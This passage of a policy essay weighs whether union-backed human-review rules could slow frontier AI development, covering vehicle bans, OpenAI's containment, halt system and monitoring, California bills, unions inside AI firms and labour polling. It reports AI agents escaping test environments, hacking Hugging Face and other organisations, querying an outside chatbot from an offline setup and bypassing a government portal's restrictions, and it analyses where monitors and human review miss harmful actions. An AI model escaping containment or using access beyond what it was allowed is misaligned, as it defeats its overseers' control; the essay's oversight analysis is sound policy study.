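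The pattern is similar for trucks. Kodiak has an office in Mountain View, California, but ran its trucks in Texas while California's ban was in force. Aurora's network extended west to Phoenix but not into California. The ban seems to have moved driving out of the state without moving all the engineering jobs, although Texas might have been the first choice anyway for its long, busy freight routes.

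Lost sales could hardly have slowed Aurora's research, since the company spent $211 million on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, more than a hundred times its revenue. Investors were paying for trucks they expected would sell later. A permanent ban in several large states might have changed their expectations, but a ban in one state evidently did not stop them from investing.

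A fatal crash slowed Uber's development much more. The company stopped all testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing privileges a week later. Uber restarted in December 2018, but only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer has since acquired the self-driving unit. An operator who prevents such a crash can therefore protect a company's development programme as well as pedestrians.

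In November 2026, Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the United States after California banned it from the state's freeways, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The pause also affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's regulator has no authority. This shows that a company may respond nationally to a restriction in one large market, although this restriction was not an operator rule.

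### What vehicles can show about general-purpose AI

A state can keep a driverless truck off its roads. It has much less power over a language model that runs in a data centre elsewhere, though it can still regulate how a local hospital uses the model. The vehicle comparisons suggest that such a rule could slow the hospital's use of the model while development continued.

The effect on development might be even smaller than it was for vehicles. Waymo has one main product and needs permission to use it in each new place. A company that sells a general-purpose model can lose hospital customers in one state and still sell the same model to programmers there and to hospitals elsewhere. It also doesn't need access to a particular city to make the model better at writing code. A broad restriction in a market as large as California could still have a national effect, as the freeway pause did, if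 the company found it easier to change its product everywhere.

The safety of general-purpose AI is also harder to measure. Researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers by crashes per mile, but IIHS found the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion. An AI agent might edit a database, send an email and order a part in the same minute, and there is no agreed unit for comparing its mistakes with a person's. A union and an employer who disagreed about whether a reviewer made such an agent safer would probably have less evidence than the two sides in the dispute over train crews.

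The Tempe operator had an easier job in one way than many people who supervise AI agents, because anyone can recognise a pedestrian in the road. But there was much less time to act, since the car kept moving by default while the operator looked down. Many agents can wait for a person. If software must stop until someone approves a bank transfer, a distracted reviewer causes a delay instead of an accident, unless they click "approve" without looking.

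## AI developers' documents and the reach of the rules

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models got past the controls that isolated them. They broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

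No union-backed rule applied to this test. The models weren't dismissing anyone, treating a patient, driving a vehicle or running a power grid, and the main model had no customers.

### Where people could lose control

People could lose control of an AI model during training, during internal deployment, while agents use it to build the next model, at release, or once customers use it in offices, hospitals and infrastructure.

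| Stage | Example of a failure | Union-backed rules in law or contracts | Union-backed bills that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | A model gets out of its test environment | None | None |
| Internal deployment | A model sends confidential data outside the company | None, unless the company uses it to discipline or dismiss staff (SB 947) | None |
| AI research by agents | Agents build a flaw into the next model | None | None |
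| Release | A model with dangerous abilities reaches the public | None | None |
| Use in workplaces | Software wrongly flags a worker or misjudges a patient | SB 947, AB 1979, the UPS and screenwriters' contracts | AB 2575 |
| Use in transport and infrastructure | Software switches off the wrong power line | Train crew rule, East Coast ports contract | SB 1011, Massachusetts operator bill |

The rules in the last two rows also have gaps. A bank would not break any of them by letting an AI agent move customers' money.

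A nurse or control-room operator might still catch a problem that began in training. If a model had learned to hide its mistakes, for example, a nurse who checked the patient could protect that patient. But the nurse couldn't repair the model, stop other hospitals from using it, or catch a failure inside the developer's own network. OpenAI has already had a failure of that kind, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

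### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 explains that the company doesn't yet trust alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors all their output. Its strongest models continually try to break through the containment so engineers can find the weak points. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

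OpenAI tightened these controls after two pauses. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks in August on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety.

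On 20 September, an agent working on a training task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

The September incident is a useful test of human-on-the-loop oversight at a frontier developer because the company published the response times. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually.

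Under a deadline OpenAI had set a month earlier for its most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that deadline applied in September, they missed it by about two hours, even though they were specialists who had been warned promptly and had the authority to stop the run. The agent was only asking a chatbot questions, which may have made the alert seem less urgent, but a more dangerous agent would have had the same two and a half hours to keep running.

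OpenAI has since described a central halt system in *Control Room*. The system connects every research job in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself breaks down, the models stop too. The halt works even if individual researchers forgot to build a stop function into their programs.

The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop a job. Control Room would therefore have helped greatly in September if staff had decided quickly and then struggled to shut down the run, but not much if they had spent most of the time deciding. Agents can also do a lot in that time. OpenAI used about 10,000 of them to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each took one action a minute, they would complete about 5,800 actions before the halt took effect.

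These measures have slowed frontier development more than any union-backed rule has. In addition to the pauses, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But the company imposed the measures on itself and can change them alone, which an employer can't do with a union contract. Its internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pause when a model reached a "Critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI was already rewriting that policy when it announced the August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

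### Models at work inside the company

Containment becomes much looser when OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It tests the model's alignment beforehand, and afterwards relies more on monitoring and on classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests or actions.

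One of these safeguards is close to a human-in-the-loop rule. Staff who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, must generally turn on Auto-Review, a feature that identifies potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user. The user then decides whether to allow the flagged actions and has no part in the rest. This could be a sensible compromise, but the user won't review a dangerous action if the software fails to flag it.

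Anthropic's figures show why companies don't ask people to check everything. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Instead, employees spent more time building tools to show what the agents were doing. Anthropic also reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

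Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. A company can respond by slowing the agents down, hiring more people or checking less, and only checking less avoids both delays and extra staffing costs. A workplace rule could prohibit that, but none of the union-backed rules applies to this work.

### Laws aimed at developers

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires large AI developers to adopt protocols for catastrophic risks, disclose certain information about their models and send reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a summary by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. Those reports include summaries of the risks from the developer's internal use of its own models. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets this law and its European obligations. The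 framework covers cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, among other risks.

SB 53 makes a developer explain its precautions, but doesn't require anyone to approve a training run. It does protect some employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks. By contrast, the April draft of SB 1011 would have protected utility workers who refused to let an AI system's proposal go ahead.

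In 2026, California lawmakers also passed two bills to set up a system of outside reviews that AI developers can decline, as the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* reports. One creates a registry of AI auditors. The other, by Senator McNerney, who also wrote SB 947 and SB 1011, sets out how a state agency will qualify and regulate organisations that assess the risks of large models.

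Three federal proposals would go further. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main difference for developers |
|---|---|---|
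| SB 53 (California) | In force | Must publish protocols and report risks |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Would face evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Would have government evaluators inside the company, and be liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

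The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because a model could not go on sale until the government approved it. But the requirement comes late, at the release stage, and the main model in the Hugging Face incident was not meant for release, so OpenAI would never have had to apply for approval.

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would reach earlier stages. They are the closest thing in these proposals to an operator rule, because the law would put a person where the machine is running. They would work for the government, so they would depend less on the company's goodwill than its own staff do. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, a more direct brake on frontier development than anything unions have won. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and a lot can change at a frontier developer in that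 time.

### SB 1011's conditions for research agents

The April draft of SB 1011 is the most demanding union-backed text on human review. According to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, the draft covered AI that put operational decisions into effect without a mandatory human approval step, recommendations that a utility had set to take effect automatically, and actions that could foreseeably cause physical harm or an outage. If a law applied an equivalent rule to an AI developer's own agents, it might cover agents that change training code, alter another agent's permissions or switch off a monitor.

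Frontier developers could easily meet the requirement for relevant expertise, because they employ many of the people who best understand these systems. Giving reviewers the required time and information would be harder, at least if people had to review every action.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August. If each took one action a minute, together they would take 1.8 million an hour. Checking every action for 20 seconds would require 10,000 people working at once, and such short checks would catch very little. If only one action in 10,000 needed approval, there would be 180 an hour to review. Spending five minutes on each would require 15 people at a time, or about 63 full-time staff to cover every hour of the week, which a large developer could easily afford.

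The weakness of the cheaper system is that software chooses the 180. OpenAI's monitoring already works similarly. Simple detectors check everything and pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators, which decide whether to alert people. Suppose the software flags 90 of every 100 harmful actions, and reviewers recognise 60% of those. The reviewers stop 54, and the other 46 go through. Training the reviewers better can't help with the ten they never see. Software also can't always judge a model's intentions from its written reasoning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has warned that this reasoning is not always an accurate picture of the model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

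SB 1011 also assumed that a reviewer would judge a single output, such as a recommendation to close a valve. OpenAI points out that checking individual actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours or days. An agent might copy a file, change a setting and schedule a job, and each step could look harmless alone. A rule for agents would have to give reviewers the whole sequence and enough time to understand it, which would make reviews longer and staffing more expensive.

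The authority to refuse would probably carry over best. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as of 2025, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. The April draft would instead have let the reviewer refuse without fear of punishment. An engineer who stops a $10 million training run over a false alarm would have good reason to want that protection.

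The ban on pressure that makes rejection "functionally impractical" is harder to apply. A regulator could order a utility to remove an awkward form or a target for accepting recommendations. At a frontier developer, much of the pressure comes from competitors and investors. A regulator could stop managers from ranking engineers by how much AI-written code they approve, but it couldn't remove the pressure engineers feel when a rival is about to release a better model.

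Some less ambitious parts of SB 1011 would work well at machine speed. Its first version required utilities to log every action an automated system took and report serious incidents within 24 hours. Software can easily keep such a log, and a deadline would prevent long delays in disclosure. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, and the authorities did not hear about it until September. The same version's 18-month trial period would be a much stronger brake. After launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was already preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra within about six weeks, so a trial that long would outlast several models.

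A rule that required a person to approve each halt of an agent would also repeat the mistake of SB 1011's first version, which might have disabled automatic shut-off valves. It would be better to let software stop an agent immediately and have a person approve the restart. A false alarm would then waste some computing time, and a slow reviewer would delay the restart instead of prolonging the danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes something similar on a larger scale. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, although it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

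### Unions inside AI companies

Staff at a frontier developer could try to win such conditions without waiting for a legislature. They already have some influence. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because its researchers had raised security concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent and "didn't quite meet the bar". Earlier that month, chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this shift to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the security incidents, though it is hard to know how much each contributed.

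Companies can ignore individual researchers, however, and those who resign lose whatever influence they had. Unions in the industry are still weak. The Alphabet Workers Union has organised at Google's parent company since 2021, but represents a small minority of the workforce. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, largely because of the company's work with militaries. That campaign shows that AI staff will sometimes organise over how others use their work, as well as over pay.

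*Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who worry about AI risk, makes the most direct argument for such unions. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, so a strike could slow development even if management objected. A union with members at several companies could stop work at all of them together. It could also protect employees who report dangers. In reply to doubts about what staff want, the post argues that the union doesn't have to be more cautious than management, because bargaining between the two might produce more caution than management would choose alone.

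That reply is weaker than it looks, because bargaining adds caution only if at least one side asks for it, and several people on the forum doubted that staff would. In *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, another discussion there, a commenter had spoken to a small, informal sample of employees at major AI companies and thought these employees were less concerned about safety than their managers. Other commenters recalled researchers who left Google for companies such as OpenAI because they found Google too slow and cautious.

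Many staff also have money at stake. An engineer who earns $400,000 a year and owns $4 million of company shares would lose the equivalent of a year's salary if a pause cut the share price by 10%. Contractors, cleaners and support staff without shares don't have this incentive to oppose a pause. One commenter suggested organising them too, along with workers in the chip supply chain. Another argued that workers without stock options have more reason than managers to be cautious, since fast progress might automate their jobs and a disaster would harm them like anyone else. Engineers with shares face the same dangers, but they can see the value of their shares every day, while the dangers are uncertain.

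American labour law would limit what a union could demand. Employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but courts usually leave decisions about what a company produces to management. A union could therefore negotiate protection for an engineer who halts a training run more easily than it could negotiate a veto over the run itself. It might also treat staffing as a working condition and ask for a minimum number of people on duty whenever agents are running, as the train crew rule requires two people on most trains.

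The figures from Wilmers and colleagues suggest that staff have considerable power for now. If human attention limits what agents can produce, a strike would hurt the company quickly. It could also be dangerous if the agents kept working while the people who respond to alerts were on strike, so the union would need to shut the agents down first. As agents need less direction, a strike will hurt the company less. Anthropic is already hiring proportionally fewer junior technical staff.

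Competition is a more serious obstacle. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. A union at OpenAI could have prolonged the pause without affecting Anthropic. OpenAI has argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If the company that falls behind is the more careful one, a union there could make the industry as a whole less safe.

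A union that covered several companies would reduce this problem. It might have a legal advantage over the executives, whose calls for a joint slowdown have helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. American antitrust law partly exempts unions that bargain over their members' working conditions. That exemption might not cover a demand to slow research across the industry, and such a demand wouldn't bind companies abroad.

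Building such a union could take years, and under American law it would normally need majority support in each group of workers it wanted to represent. One forum commenter proposed a looser alternative, an international association of machine learning workers modelled on the groups that atomic scientists formed after the Second World War. It could start with a minority at each company and publicly support a pause at all of them. Its members would have less protection than members of a recognised union. American law protects some collective action by non-union workers, but mainly when it concerns their own working conditions, so a researcher who refused to train a model because it might endanger the public could find it hard to qualify for that protection.

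## Surveys and public statements on what unions and workers want

American unions want people to keep the final say over hiring, discipline and dismissal, and most voters seem to agree. Few unions have asked for limits on how companies develop frontier models, and the construction unions want to build the data centres used to train them.

### The AFL-CIO poll

In May 2026, the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 American unions, published a poll about its own programme for AI at work. The most popular proposal, with 95% support, was to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on anything that affects an individual worker's employment, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. The poll also found that 94% of respondents thought employers should tell workers if AI was monitoring them, but only 7% of those with jobs said their own employer had done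 so.

The AFL-CIO sponsored the poll and worked on it with David Binder Research, a polling firm. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives a sample of 1,588 respondents, but People's World gives 1,164 registered voters, including extra interviews that raised the number of union members to 364, and a margin of error of 2.9 points. That margin fits the smaller sample, since 1,588 people would give about 2.5. The difference hardly matters for a result of 95%. The AFL-CIO's description of the respondents as "working people" matters more, because a sample of registered voters includes retirees and leaves out workers who aren't citizens.

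The proposal was also easy to support, since its wording mentioned no drawbacks or alternatives. Elsewhere in its press release, *New Polling*, the AFL-CIO says only that agreement with human oversight was above 72%, presumably because that figure comes from a differently worded question.

Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works mostly for Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people through online panels in March, without a union sponsor. It found that 57% thought AI was advancing too fast, 26% thought the pace was right and 2% thought it was too slow. The question was about speed, so the result can't confirm the 95% figure, but it suggests that unease about AI is not just a product of union polling. Respondents were split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Evidently, many of those who think AI is advancing too fast are not pessimistic about its future.

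### A principle and its price

Supporters of almost any review rule could cite the 95%, because respondents could have said yes whether they imagined a manager interviewing the worker or just giving a quick signature. A person makes the decision under both the June draft of SB 947, which included an independent investigation, and the weaker law that Newsom signed. The principle in the poll is also broader than the law, because it would cover pay and shifts as well as discipline and dismissal.

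A poll about a costly rule would have to mention the cost. A human operator would add about $2 a mile to the cost of a robotaxi ride, so pollsters could ask people whether they would pay $10 more for a five-mile ride. Support might fall sharply for taxis but stay high for dismissals, where an hour of human review costs the public almost nothing.

Opponents of unions can get lopsided numbers too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commissioned the *2025 National Survey on Unions* (2025), in which 90% of voters opposed "government-mandated union contracts without worker approval". Few people would favour a contract described like that, just as few would want software to make the final decisions about their job. Neither result shows what voters would give up for the policies they prefer.

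Strikes are better evidence of how much workers want limits on AI, because strikers lose pay. Mills Rodrigo (2025) points out in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* that AI was one of the main sticking points when Hollywood's actors and screenwriters stopped work for months in 2023. They were also striking over pay, so it is hard to say how much they sacrificed for the limits on AI alone. Those limits concerned their own scripts, faces and voices.

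### What unions say they want

In 2025, the UC Berkeley Labor Center analysed 19 statements on AI by 17 unions and worker organisations, and found that none called for a complete ban on using the technology. It identified four broad themes:

- Limits on harmful uses, including a human decision on hiring, firing and promotion, and more control for workers over their data.
- A central role for workers in bargaining over AI and designing it.
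- Better jobs, with AI assisting workers instead of replacing them.
- Effects on society, such as environmental damage, inequality and threats to democracy.

Kung Feng, who co-wrote the analysis, told Mills Rodrigo that the statements were especially consistent about involving workers and affected communities in design and deployment. The four themes did not include loss of control of advanced AI.

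The AFL-CIO's own principles, published in October 2025, have a similar emphasis. By a rough count, jobs or livelihoods come up in five of the eight principles, safety in four and surveillance in two. None mentions people losing control of an AI system. The nearest reference is to employers using AI to "monitor, evaluate and control workers".

Two of the AFL-CIO's demands could still affect AI developers. It wants unions to take part in publicly funded AI research, and it wants AI companies held liable when their systems harm workers or the public. The first demand would not cover most frontier training, which private companies fund. A frontier developer could be held liable under the second, but usually only after its model had harmed someone.

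These statements come from union leaders, and members may disagree with them or with one another. *The Varied Voice of Labor* (2025), a study from Harvard Law School's labour centre, warns that most surveys include too few union members to compare different parts of the labour movement. The AFL-CIO's poll has this problem. It included 364 union members, so the margin of error for the whole group is about 5 points. If 30 of them were nurses, the margin for nurses would be about 18 points. The poll can't show whether nurses and electricians want different things from AI, although their unions clearly do.

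### Two texts signed with AI safety groups

The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces a letter on AI and workers that 40 organisations sent to Congress in spring 2026. The signatories included the AFL-CIO, several of its largest unions and Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, added its name after the letter had gone to Congress.

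The signatories mainly demanded a national minimum of protection with "a core focus on workers' rights and livelihoods". They also wanted a new commission of House Democrats to listen to members who understand labour issues. They made no specific demands about how companies train, test, release or shut down frontier models.

Another demand is that Congress leave states free to pass stronger laws. This matters indirectly to AI developers because it would protect California's SB 53, the law on developers' precautions, as well as SB 947. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the flight attendants' union later took the same position in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, giving a "hard no" to a federal bill that would override state laws.

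To show public support, the letter's signatories cited polls in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured keeping existing rules on AI security. Smaller majorities, 63% and 59%, favoured new regulations to protect society. The difference roughly fits a public that likes safeguards in general but is less sure about adding to them. Neither question was about workplaces.

Some unions have endorsed much stronger demands on developers. The AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. Its supporters want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. They also want powerful systems to have an off-switch, and highly autonomous ones to undergo independent review before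 development begins.

This is the best evidence that part of the labour movement wants people to control frontier AI as well as workplace software. But endorsing a declaration takes a union little effort, and this one contains 33 principles. A teachers' union might have joined mainly for the principles on protecting children, and an actors' union for those on data rights. Most large unions have not endorsed it.

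The public also seems to like the declaration's ideas. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and 9% disagreed. Eighty-three percent wanted people to be able to shut down powerful systems promptly. The headline result, 80% to 10% in favour of keeping humans in charge, is less informative because respondents had to choose between a package that included human control, child protection and corporate accountability, and one that combined rapid progress with few rules. Neither package suited someone who wanted both strict rules for children's chatbots and fast medical research.

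The unions' later work with the letter's lead organisers has focused on workers' income and bargaining power. On 30 November, the Economic Policy Institute published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. It is the second in a series of policy briefs, after one on unemployment insurance.

### Union leaders beside Bernie Sanders

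On 16 April 2026, leaders of several major unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders at a press conference on AI. According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", and Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers demanded that workers get a fair share of the profits. AFT president Randi Weingarten wanted to make sure that a human being was "in charge of society — not a robot and not a chatbot".

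Sanders was campaigning for a moratorium on building AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. His office said the moratorium bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Frontier training needs enormous computing power, so a moratorium could restrain it much more directly than a rule about dismissals.

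Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that of those on the platform with Sanders, only the leaders of the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly supported a slowdown, and that of those two unions, only the nurses' had formally endorsed the bill. "We did not call for the moratorium," Weingarten said afterwards. "We are calling for protections and safeguards."

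Even the nurses' reasons are mostly about work. National Nurses United (2026) objects that hospitals use software from the data company Palantir to automate staffing and bed allocation so they can employ fewer nurses and control those who remain. A halt to data centre construction would affect frontier training whatever the union's motive, so the motive doesn't matter for the brake claim. But it could matter in negotiations, because the union would have less reason to keep fighting data centres if hospitals agreed to strong limits on staffing software.

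Other unions want the data centres built. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation representing more than three million workers, has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft to build facilities and train workers. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the AFL-CIO in Massachusetts, also opposed a moratorium and told Axios that "we can build data centers responsibly" (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026).

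At its convention in June, the AFL-CIO demanded that companies build data centres with union labour and pay their share of energy and water costs. It also called for workplace safeguards, including transparency when employers use AI in hiring. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, thought the resolution fell short.

Sanders has since gone much further. On 3 September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The announcement named no union supporters. It came more than four months after the April event, so the leaders who joined Sanders there can't be counted as backers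 of this bill.

| Proposal or statement | Union support | Demands about workplaces | Demands on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO principles, October 2025 | AFL-CIO | Human review, appeals and a right to override AI | Liability for harm, and a union role in publicly funded research |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | AFT, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Only general ones, such as democratic support for changes to work | No superintelligence until it is safe, off-switches, independent review |
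| Letter to Congress, spring 2026 | AFL-CIO and many unions | National minimum protections for workers | None specific, but states could still regulate |
| Data centre moratorium bill | National Nurses United formally; construction unions opposed | Safeguards before building resumes | No new AI data centres until then |
| AFL-CIO resolution, June 2026 | AFL-CIO | Safeguards, including transparency in hiring | Union labour on data centres, and a share of energy and water costs |
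| Superintelligence bill, September 2026 | None named in the announcement | None in the announcement | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development |

### Should AI safety advocates campaign on jobs?

Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe think that campaigning on jobs is the best way to win public support. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer for its article *The AI safety movement needs normies* that his main concern was existential risk, but that campaigners had to "take side roads to get to the destination". The labour-led ban that Sterri and Skjelbred propose depends on a similar hope.

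Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for the advocacy group Humans First, makes the more political argument that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what is in it. McCoy also thinks the two causes stem from the same problem, which is that a small group of unaccountable investors and executives is gathering enormous power, and sees lost jobs as a symptom of it.

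Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would try to satisfy everybody and drop existential risk from its agenda. He also doubts that popular causes, such as data centre moratoriums, make good policy. He thinks the safety community's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

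According to Transformer, a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey found that existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. That makes protections against it an obvious thing for lawmakers to trade away, but it also means that advocates may need allies to get them into a bill at all. The 69% support for prohibiting superintelligence doesn't change this much, because voters can agree with a proposal without caring whether their representative delivers it.

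Suppose a bill required human review of dismissals and outside approval of large training runs, and AI companies offered to stop opposing it if lawmakers removed the approval requirement. Under that deal, most unions would get nearly everything they had asked for, and the construction unions might be relieved, but the safety groups would have spent their effort on a law about dismissals. Conversely, a safety group might accept a federal law with strict rules for frontier developers even if it overrode state laws such as SB 947. The unions would surely fight such a federal law.

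The alliance has been easiest to maintain where both sides need the same thing, such as states' freedom to legislate. The letter and the declaration suggest that each side will sign a text built around the other's concerns, but signing didn't require either to give up a law it wanted. Union lobbying might have helped SB 833, California's failed bill on state-run infrastructure, which had no union among its listed supporters. Leicht's worry will be tested harder if Congress ever offers unions a strong workplace law on the condition that frontier development is left alone.
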